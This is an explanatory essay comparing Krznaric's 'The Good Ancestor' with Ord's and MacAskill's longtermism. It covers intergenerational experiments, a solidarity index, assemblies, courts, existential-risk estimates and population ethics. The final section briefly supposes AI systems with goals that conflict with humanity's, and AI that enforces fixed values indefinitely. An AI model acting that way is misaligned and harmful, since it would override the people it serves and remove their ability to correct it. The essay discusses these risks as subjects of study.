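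Ordinary groups chose the sustainable option, B, in 7 of 25 decisions, or 28%. In other groups, the experimenters told one member to negotiate on behalf of later groups, and these groups chose B in 21 of 35 decisions, or 60%. The representative also influenced the other members, 54% of whom favoured B by the end of the discussion, compared with 28% of people in ordinary groups. However, the 60 decisions were not independent, because each group could see what its predecessors had chosen. They came from only 12 separate chains, so the evidence is weaker than the number of decisions might suggest.

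The effect also failed to appear when researchers repeated the experiment in Dhaka, Bangladesh. They then asked all three members to say what the next generation would want before choosing for themselves, which worked much better. In Nepal, another team had groups record their reasons for later generations to read. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, tested the Dhaka method on 97 people who decided alone.

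| Who was deciding and what changed | Sustainable choices without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese students, one member speaks for the future | 28% | 60% |
| Dhaka residents, one member speaks for the future | about 30% | about 30% |
| Dhaka residents, everyone first takes the next generation's view | about 30% | over 80% |
| Nepalese participants, reasons go on record | 64% | 85% |
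| Individuals alone, after taking the next generation's view | 34% | 45% |

An experiment in Taiwan tested a choice closer to real policy. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, surveyed 950 people online and asked about half of them to imagine life in a future generation. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over a scheme without one by 11%. But nobody had to pay the tax, and in an earlier study the paper cites, imagining future generations did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

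Future Design therefore has better evidence behind it than most ideas for political reform, but its effects vary widely from place to place. Saijo himself warns that the Japanese results may not carry over to countries with other traditions of government, and that nobody has followed the effects for long enough. He also reports that some rival methods didn't work in the laboratory, including Demeny voting, which gives parents extra votes for their children. A town that wants to try Future Design would do well to also hold ordinary meetings and compare the results.

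### Democracies and dictators

Krznaric argues for more democracy partly in response to some people worried about the environment who have wanted less of it. In his openDemocracy article *To solve the climate crisis, we need more democracy, not less*, he quotes the scientist James Lovelock, who said in 2010 that it might be necessary to put democracy "on hold". Krznaric responds with the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, which scores countries on how much they invest or sacrifice for later generations. The scientist Jamie McQuilkin created the index and analysed it with Krznaric for the book.

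The index has ten indicators, which the Intergenerational Solidarity Index's *About the Index* sets out:

| Part of the index | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Environmental | Change in forest cover; economic output relative to carbon footprint; share of energy from renewables and nuclear power |
| Economic | Wealth inequality; current account balance; national saving, adjusted for losses such as resource depletion |
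| Social | Primary pupils per teacher; child mortality compared with what a country's income would predict; birth rate |
| Penalty | Fossil fuel production per person |

Each indicator gives a score of up to 100. McQuilkin averages the three in each of the first three parts and then combines the results:

total = ∛(environmental × economic × social) × (penalty score ÷ 100)^0.1

Multiplying the parts stops a country from making up for a very low score in one with high scores in the others. A country with scores of 90, 90 and 10 gets 43 before the penalty, compared with 63 under a simple average. Norway, a major oil and gas exporter, ranks only 26th because of the penalty.

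In the 2019 index, which covers 122 countries, democracies scored an average of 60 and autocracies 42. Democracies took 21 of the top 25 places, and autocracies 21 of the bottom 25. Krznaric's treatment of China is less convincing. He says it doesn't make the "top tier", but his table stops at 24th place and China is 25th, ahead of Germany (28th), Britain (45th) and the United States (62nd).

A correlation across countries can't show that democracy causes governments to plan further ahead. Democracies tend to be richer, and rich countries can afford more teachers. Democracies also tend to have lower birth rates, and the index gives its top mark to 1.8 children per woman. Causation could also run the other way, if countries with educated and fairly equal populations find it easier to stay democratic. And the indicators measure outcomes such as forest loss, which can result from beetles and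 storms as well as logging, and may have little to do with anyone's concern for the future.

*Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) addresses some of these problems. The researchers built their own measure of how far governments serve their citizens' long-term interests, using indicators of health, education and the quality of decisions in more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. Democracies scored higher on average. Controlling for differences between countries reduced the gap, but it stayed above 0.85 standard deviations in every decade. The researchers conclude that autocrats have probably not governed for the long term, though they say they can't rule out the influence of factors they did not observe.

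That is enough to reject the claim that dictators generally do better, which was Krznaric's main target. It doesn't support his particular reforms, because the successful democracies may owe their scores to something else. In his review, *How to be a Good Ancestor*, Duncan Green of Oxfam (2020) writes that he was excited to find that the index identified countries combining democracy with long-term policy, but disappointed that Krznaric didn't investigate how they had managed it. Costa Rica, Nepal and Uruguay are all near the top, and a history of how they got there would have been more useful than another proposal.

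### Assemblies, commissioners and courts

Krznaric would like to replace the House of Lords with a citizens' assembly, whose members are randomly selected from the public. He told Mason there was "very strong evidence" that assemblies think further ahead than ordinary politicians, because their members have no election to worry about and have time to consider the risks. His main example is Ireland, where an assembly helped bring about the 2018 referendum that ended the constitutional ban on abortion. The Irish case shows that an assembly can help politicians break a deadlock, but it is weak evidence about concern for future people, because abortion was a dispute among living ones.

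A closer test came in 2019, when the French government convened 150 randomly selected citizens. They drew up 149 proposals for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three at once, and his government weakened many of the others. The citizens were willing to think ahead, but the politicians who received their proposals still had elections to fight. Krznaric anticipates this problem and wants assemblies to have some power to enforce their proposals. This would make them harder to ignore, but voters would be unable to remove the people making binding decisions.

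The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and it created a commissioner to advise them and review their work. Jones (2020) notes in *Book Review* that the commissioner has no power to strike down or enact policies. The best-known case is a proposed motorway around Newport, which the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road against the planning inspector's recommendation. He cited its cost and the damage to wetlands, so the Act may have strengthened the case against the road without deciding the matter.

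Guardian posts with stronger powers have not lasted long. In 2001 Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations who could ask for time to examine bills, but it let the post lapse five years later. Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and downgraded the post from 2012. Governments have a reason to get rid of a guardian who can obstruct them, and future people can't vote to keep the post.

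Courts are harder for a government to abolish, and Krznaric also supports legal rights for future generations. He told Mason that a 1993 case in the Philippines had established such rights, after the lawyer Antonio Oposa sued the government over logging licences on behalf of 43 children. The Supreme Court let the children sue on behalf of generations yet unborn, but it sent the case back to a lower court without cancelling the licences.

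He was more pessimistic about Our Children's Trust, an American organisation that brings climate cases for young people, and said "They're probably going to lose." He was right about its most famous case, *Juliana v. United States*. A federal appeals court had already ruled in January 2020 that the 21 plaintiffs had no standing to sue, because a court could not order the remedy they wanted. The plaintiffs amended their complaint, but the case ended in March 2025 when the US Supreme Court declined to hear it.

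But the organisation won in Montana. In *Held v. Montana*, a judge ruled in 2023 that the state had violated the rights of 16 young people by forbidding officials to consider greenhouse gas emissions when reviewing projects. The state's supreme court upheld the decision in December 2024. Montana's constitution, unlike the US Constitution, already required the state to maintain a "clean and healthful environment" for "present and future generations". This is decent evidence for Krznaric's advice to write future people into the law, although the plaintiffs who won were alive and could describe harm to themselves.

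### Whether any of it could happen

Andrew Anthony, who reviewed the book for the Observer, thought its proposals too far from present politics to judge. His criticism is fair to the House of the Future, which Krznaric proposes as a replacement for the House of Lords, and to his hope that self-governing cities will take over much of the work of nation states. It is less fair to Future Design or the Welsh Act, which already exist, so researchers can study them.

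Green's objection is harder to answer. He calls *The Good Ancestor* a "significant book" with huge and crucial ideas, but says it lacks a theory of change, an account of who would bring about the reforms and how. Krznaric often writes about what "we" should do, and Green asks who "we" are, how they would take power, and what would happen if they disagreed about the best way to be a good ancestor. For example, a wind farm can help the climate but spoil a habitat, so two people who both care about 2150 may vote differently on it.

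In reply, Krznaric told Mason that campaigners for women's votes in Britain founded their first organisation in 1867 and needed more than fifty years to succeed. He added that Adam Smith lived through the start of the Industrial Revolution without noticing it, so people today may also be missing the start of another great change. The second argument proves very little, because people would also notice nothing if no such change were under way.

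He developed the first argument in *History for Tomorrow* (2024), which looks to the past for examples of people overcoming crises and injustice together. When the Spanish edition came out, he told Azahara Palomeque that he wrote the book out of frustration with politicians who think only of the next election and expect technology to solve every problem (Palomeque, 2026, *Mirar al pasado puede ayudar a orientarnos en este presente turbulento*). He said that a driver watches the road ahead but also checks the mirror, and that he wanted to look at what had gone right as well as at the usual warnings. The book also comes closer to the theory of change that Green wanted. Krznaric argues that rapid change tends to come when a crisis coincides with a strong social movement and new ideas that people can take up.

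London's sewers fit part of that pattern, because Bazalgette already had plans when the Great Stink made Parliament act. But a history of successes can show only that change is possible. To learn how likely it is, Krznaric would also have to count the crises that produced nothing and the movements that failed. The comparison with women's suffrage also fits climate change poorly, because carbon dioxide builds up while campaigners wait. A woman who got the vote in 1918 could use it however long she had waited, but a fifty-year climate campaign would leave later generations with a much bigger problem than a five-year one.

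## How the book compares with Ord's and MacAskill's longtermism

The harm done by a slow climate campaign depends partly on what else could go wrong in the meantime. Toby Ord and William MacAskill care about future generations as much as Krznaric does, but they worry more about engineered diseases and artificial intelligence than about the climate. Krznaric doesn't seem to have commented publicly on effective altruism, so a comparison has to rely on what the three men have written and said, and on reviews of their work.

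### Ord and the danger of losing everything

In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about his book, Ord starts from the fact that our species has survived about 2,000 centuries of asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers. If these had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, our chance of lasting this long would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. At 0.1% a century it would have been about 14%, so the real risk is probably lower than that. But having survived natural dangers is no reassurance about those that people have only just created, such as nuclear weapons and laboratory-made viruses.

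Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the best futures still open to us. Extinction would destroy that potential, but so would an irreversible collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book, raises the objection that later generations will be cleverer than us and can solve their own problems. Ord's definition helps him answer this, because later generations may well solve most of their problems but can't undo a permanent loss.

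Ord estimates the chance of such a catastrophe within 100 years:

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural causes | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | about 1 in 10 |
| Everything, including dangers nobody has foreseen | about 1 in 6 |

Ord's estimates are his own judgements. He warns in *The Precipice* that "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). Krznaric cites the one-in-six figure, which Andrew Anthony's Observer review wrongly describes as our chance of becoming extinct. The figure also covers collapses and dystopias that people would survive, so Ord's figure for extinction alone must be lower.

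Ord doesn't base his case on the number of future people. He told the Future of Life Institute that the usual argument, which multiplies a tiny chance of extinction by 10³⁰ future lives, had always struck him as "a bit like a trick". One of his other reasons is very close to Krznaric's Golden Rule between generations, and draws on the idea of a partnership of the generations from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer. Ord says we couldn't make even a crude iron shovel without knowledge handed down from earlier people. He argues that we can't give anything back to the dead, so we should pass on what we inherited, and that if we didn't, we would be the first of 10,000 generations to fail.

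Krznaric told Mason he considers Burke "ultra conservative" because Burke opposed the French Revolution. Krznaric's and Ord's different attitudes to Burke reflect a disagreement about what we have inherited from past generations. Ord mostly sees a gift that we must not lose, pointing out that lifespans have more than doubled in 200 years. Krznaric also sees the racism and fossil-fuel economies that came with it.

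### MacAskill and changes that last

MacAskill's argument has three steps: future people matter, there could be a great many of them, and we can improve their lives. He supports the first step in *What We Owe the Future*, a short summary of his book, by imagining that he drops a glass bottle on a hiking trail. If a child will cut herself on the shards, it makes no moral difference whether it happens next week or in a hundred years. Krznaric makes the same point with the example of a bomb on a train.

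For the second step, MacAskill notes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years and that ours is about 300,000 years old. If we last that long, we have 700,000 years left. At the constant birth rate used for Krznaric's figure of nearly 7 trillion, 94.5 trillion people would be born in that time.

The third step is the hardest, because the effects of most actions fade. MacAskill judges a possible change by three things, in a framework that Hyde (2023) criticises along with the rest of his "ethical calculus". Significance is how much better the change makes the world while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how far it depends on someone acting, since a change that would have happened anyway earns little credit. They multiply:

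long-term value = significance × persistence × contingency

Suppose a reform makes the world better by 10 units a year for 100 years, but 90% of that benefit would have come anyway. Its value is 10 × 100 × 0.1 = 100. A reform that adds 1 unit a year for 10,000 years, with a contingency of a half, is worth 5,000. The formula therefore gives much more weight to changes that are hard to undo, and small errors in estimating persistence can outweigh everything else.

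MacAskill's main historical example is the abolition of slavery. He argues that it depended on campaigners such as the Quaker Benjamin Lay and wasn't an automatic result of industrialisation. Slavery was still very profitable for Britain, and abolishing it cost the government 40% of a year's spending. This is good evidence that Britain didn't abolish slavery to save money, but it doesn't show how long slavery would otherwise have lasted. In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile review of MacAskill's book, the philosopher Rupert Read and a co-author point out that societies have abolished slavery many times. If so, abolition may be both less contingent and less permanent than MacAskill thinks.

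MacAskill's greatest fear about values is lock-in, when one set of values dominates for an extremely long time. Prospect explains this with his image of civilisation as molten glass, which people can still shape now but which may harden. Since our own values may be wrong, the safest response is to keep societies open to argument and experiment.

This is awkward for Krznaric, who told Mason that humanity needs "a single guiding transcendent goal". A goal for the whole species could become fixed too early. Krznaric's best reply is that one-planet thriving limits what people may do to the Earth and leaves most other questions open. People can't change their minds about how to live if the Earth has become uninhabitable.

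### Seven generations or a million years

Krznaric and MacAskill describe the neglect of future people in almost the same words. MacAskill, quoted in The Conversation, writes that they can't vote or "bargain or trade with us". He also uses the seventh-generation principle that Krznaric admires. His summary cites the constitution of the Iroquois Confederacy, which tells its leaders to consider future generations, and his book quotes the Onondaga faithkeeper Oren Lyons on the seventh generation.

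The translator Christopher MacDonald thinks longtermists have misunderstood the seventh-generation principle. In Resilience's *Seventh Generation vs. (sigh) 'Longtermism'* (2023), he argues that the principle is about kinship, and that seven generations is roughly as far as a chain of people holding hands could reach across one long life. Longtermists replace these relatives with a huge number of strangers. This is a good point, and it applies to Krznaric's 7 trillion as well. MacDonald's complaint that longtermists leave climate change off their lists of existential risks is less fair. He was reading a newspaper article by MacAskill, but MacAskill's website lists extreme climate change, and so does Ord.

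Ord's horizon is far longer than seven generations. He told the Future of Life Institute that the Earth should stay habitable for at least 500 million years, and that some stars will still be burning in 10 trillion years. But he and MacAskill mostly recommend actions for this century. The long horizon matters because it makes extinction worse compared with other disasters.

Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion and the second only 80 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was still far more important than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. Ord agrees. Krznaric's Golden Rule covers how to treat later generations, but it gives no reason to make sure that there are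 any. He needs another reason for that, such as his belief that we belong to a great chain of life that we have no right to break.

### Would more people be better?

MacAskill goes further and argues that it is good to create happy people. He writes that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation twice as large would be "twice as good". Read and his co-author argue against this with an example in which 100 people have a happiness of 100 each, or 10,000 units in total. Doubling everyone's happiness would bring the total to 20,000, but adding 20,000 people with a happiness of 1 would bring it to 30,000. Anyone who judges only by total happiness must prefer the larger population, where most lives are barely worth living.

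Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion, and MacAskill is willing to accept it in theory. But he is unsure which theory is right, so for practical decisions he counts a new life as a benefit only if it is better than some modest threshold. If the threshold were 2, each of the 20,000 extra people would make the world slightly worse. In *On Being a Good Ancestor*, a joint review of Krznaric's and MacAskill's books, Christman (2022) is therefore wrong to say that MacAskill wants us to do everything we can to bring about a vast, barely happy population. MacAskill can think one imaginary world is better than another without trying to build it.

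Krznaric cites the trillions of people who may live in the future to show how many we might harm, but he never says that a larger future population would be better. The index he uses to rank countries gives its top score to a birth rate of 1.8 children per woman, at which each generation would be about 14% smaller than the last. Read and his co-author also want lower birth rates, while MacAskill worries that there may be too few people to keep science advancing and the economy growing. Ord's position depends less than Krznaric's or MacAskill's on whether a larger population is better, because he also appeals to the people who would die in a catastrophe and to our debts to the past.

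Krznaric's silence on whether creating people is good in itself leaves a problem unresolved. If it never is, a painless end to humanity might wrong nobody, because the people who would have lived will never exist. Most readers will think it would still be terrible. MacAskill can explain why, but he has to accept some strange calculations about the value of additional lives.

### Growth, technology and space

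The sharpest longtermist criticism of Krznaric comes from Fin Moorhouse's Goodreads review of January 2021. Moorhouse liked the book's examples and metaphors but found it "strangely pessimistic about human ingenuity". He also complained that Krznaric praises the 1972 report *Limits to Growth* as prophetic without mentioning anything it got wrong, and shows almost no interest in space settlement. Moorhouse is hardly neutral, since he now works at Forethought, a research organisation where MacAskill is a senior research fellow.

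Krznaric objects to relying on inventions whose failure nobody could reverse. Engineers have no second planet on which to test a scheme to cool this one, and he fears that such a scheme might stop the Asian monsoon. He isn't against all technology, and told Mason that without modern medicine his partner might well have died giving birth to their twins. He also doesn't rule out settling Mars once humanity lives within the Earth's limits. Ord thinks that settling other stars could make our future almost unlimited, but he also says that we have to survive the present first. He and Krznaric disagree more about what survival requires than about Mars.

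Moorhouse makes a reasonable point about growth. Krznaric says that nothing grows forever, but growth need not reach its limit this century. Many poor countries still need growth, and cheap solar power came from the kind of ingenuity he tends to play down.

Read and his co-author make the opposite criticism of MacAskill, accusing him of an obsession with endless growth. They say he assumes that the average person will be five times richer by 2100, and ignores evidence that ecological damage could bring civilisation down first. The word "endless" is unfair because, as Christman notes, MacAskill expects the economy to stop growing eventually. MacAskill points out that growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply output by about 10⁸⁶, far more than the number of atoms in our galaxy. But Read's criticism still has force without that word, because a limit thousands of years away doesn't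 help if growth does irreversible damage by 2100.

They also disagree about whether people can refuse a dangerous technology. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that he doesn't recommend trying to slow technological progress in general, because other countries would overtake any that held back. He would rather improve humanity's wisdom, including its international institutions. Read and his co-author reply that governments have already given up biological and chemical weapons by treaty. Their example only partly supports them, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 biological weapons treaty and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which reportedly made 20 tons of smallpox. But the treaty did make such weapons illegitimate, and most countries have never tried to build them.

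### Splitting a billion pounds

Suppose a government has £1 billion to divide between cutting emissions and preventing engineered pandemics. Ord would ask how much existential risk each pound removes. If the whole sum could reduce either risk by 1%, spending it on pandemics would lower the chance of existential catastrophe by 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 for climate. To match the pandemic spending, the money would have to remove a share of climate risk about 33 times as large.

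MacAskill would also favour work on pandemics, partly because fewer people are doing it. Emissions cuts score well on persistence because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long, but they score worse on contingency. The world already spends more than a trillion dollars a year on clean energy, so another billion pounds may change little. Ord says the biological weapons treaty has a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant. A few million pounds for inspectors could pay for work that nobody would otherwise do.

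Krznaric would probably spend most of the money on cutting emissions. People already emit more carbon dioxide than the Earth can absorb, which breaks his basic ecological rule, and the damage is certain, whereas an engineered pandemic is only possible. He would still spend some on pandemics, since he mentioned engineered ones to Mason as a reason for long-term thinking. But he has no method for deciding how to divide the money between the dangers.

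The longtermist answer depends heavily on Ord's estimates. If his pandemic figure were ten times too high and his climate figure ten times too low, the ranking would reverse. Forecasters on the website Metaculus provide a rough check. MacAskill reports that they put the chance of a pandemic killing more than 95% of people this century at almost 1%. That is less than a third of Ord's pandemic figure, even though humanity might recover from such a pandemic, but still about ten times his estimate for climate change.

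Ord's calculation also leaves out harms that fall short of an existential catastrophe. Climate change can ruin millions of lives without coming close to ending civilisation, and a government has to count those lives too. So Ord has a strong case for giving the next billion to pandemic prevention, which gets so little money now, but a much weaker case for moving money out of existing climate programmes.

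### Who should do the work

When Mason asked what listeners could do today, Krznaric suggested asking whether to buy an avocado flown in from Peru. He also recommended joining campaigns and described how he and his partner gave their votes in a general election to their 11-year-old twins. MacAskill thinks shopping is the wrong place to start. Someone in a rich country who cut their carbon footprint to zero would save about 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. He says giving $1,000 to a very effective climate charity would prevent 100 times as much, or one tonne per dollar. That figure depends on guesses about how far the charity influences governments and inventors, but even if it is ten times too optimistic, the donation would still prevent far more emissions than giving up avocados.

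Most of Krznaric's book, however, is about what people can do together through assemblies, courts and social movements. MacAskill puts more weight on choosing a career and giving money away. Christman objects that people without money or scientific talent may have little to contribute to MacAskill's project. But he credits MacAskill with persuading well-off people to donate. He also praises effective altruists for promoting mosquito nets against malaria, and admits that he wouldn't have thought of buying them himself.

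Christman is no kinder to Krznaric, whose book he calls "intellectual smooth jazz". He objects to the claim that "we" are ruining the Earth. He argues that the owners of capital have built an economy in which other people can't earn a living without helping to ruin the planet. Like Green's objection, this is a fair criticism of Krznaric's vague "we", though Krznaric does blame speculative finance and wants to break up the largest technology companies or bring them into public ownership.

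Christman's deepest objection to MacAskill is that history often turns out differently from what people intended, so we should act kindly and stop treating the future as a problem to solve. MacAskill can answer that this unpredictability is why he recommends keeping options open and learning more before acting. A government would also need more than kindness to decide whether to inspect a virus laboratory.

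### Artificial intelligence

Krznaric treats AI as one danger among many. In *History for Tomorrow* he gives it one of ten chapters and compares it with financial capitalism, another human invention that became very hard to control. Ord considers it the largest single risk, and according to *Critical Review of The Precipice*, it makes up about ten of the seventeen percentage points in his total risk estimate. MacAskill agrees that AI could kill everyone, but he also fears that it could make lock-in possible, because an AI system could keep enforcing the same values indefinitely, whereas dictators die and their successors change course. Krznaric worries about dynasties such as North Korea's, so he has good reason to take that possibility more seriously than he does.

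AI has become more central to Ord's and MacAskill's work since their books came out. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argues that companies can now improve AI by using more computing power when it runs, so rules based only on the computing power used to train it may miss dangerous systems. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, Mounk asks MacAskill whether AI threatens humanity. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss how governments could cope if AI greatly speeds up research.

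MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays, also from 2025, bring him somewhat closer to Krznaric. He multiplies the chance that humanity survives this century by how good the future will be if it does, as a share of the best we could achieve. Suppose the first is 80% and the second 10%. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of its potential. Removing all risk to survival would raise that to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. The percentages are only illustrative, and improving the distant future may be much harder than preventing a pandemic. But if MacAskill is right, longtermists should spend more time on what kind of society survives, which is the question Krznaric starts from.
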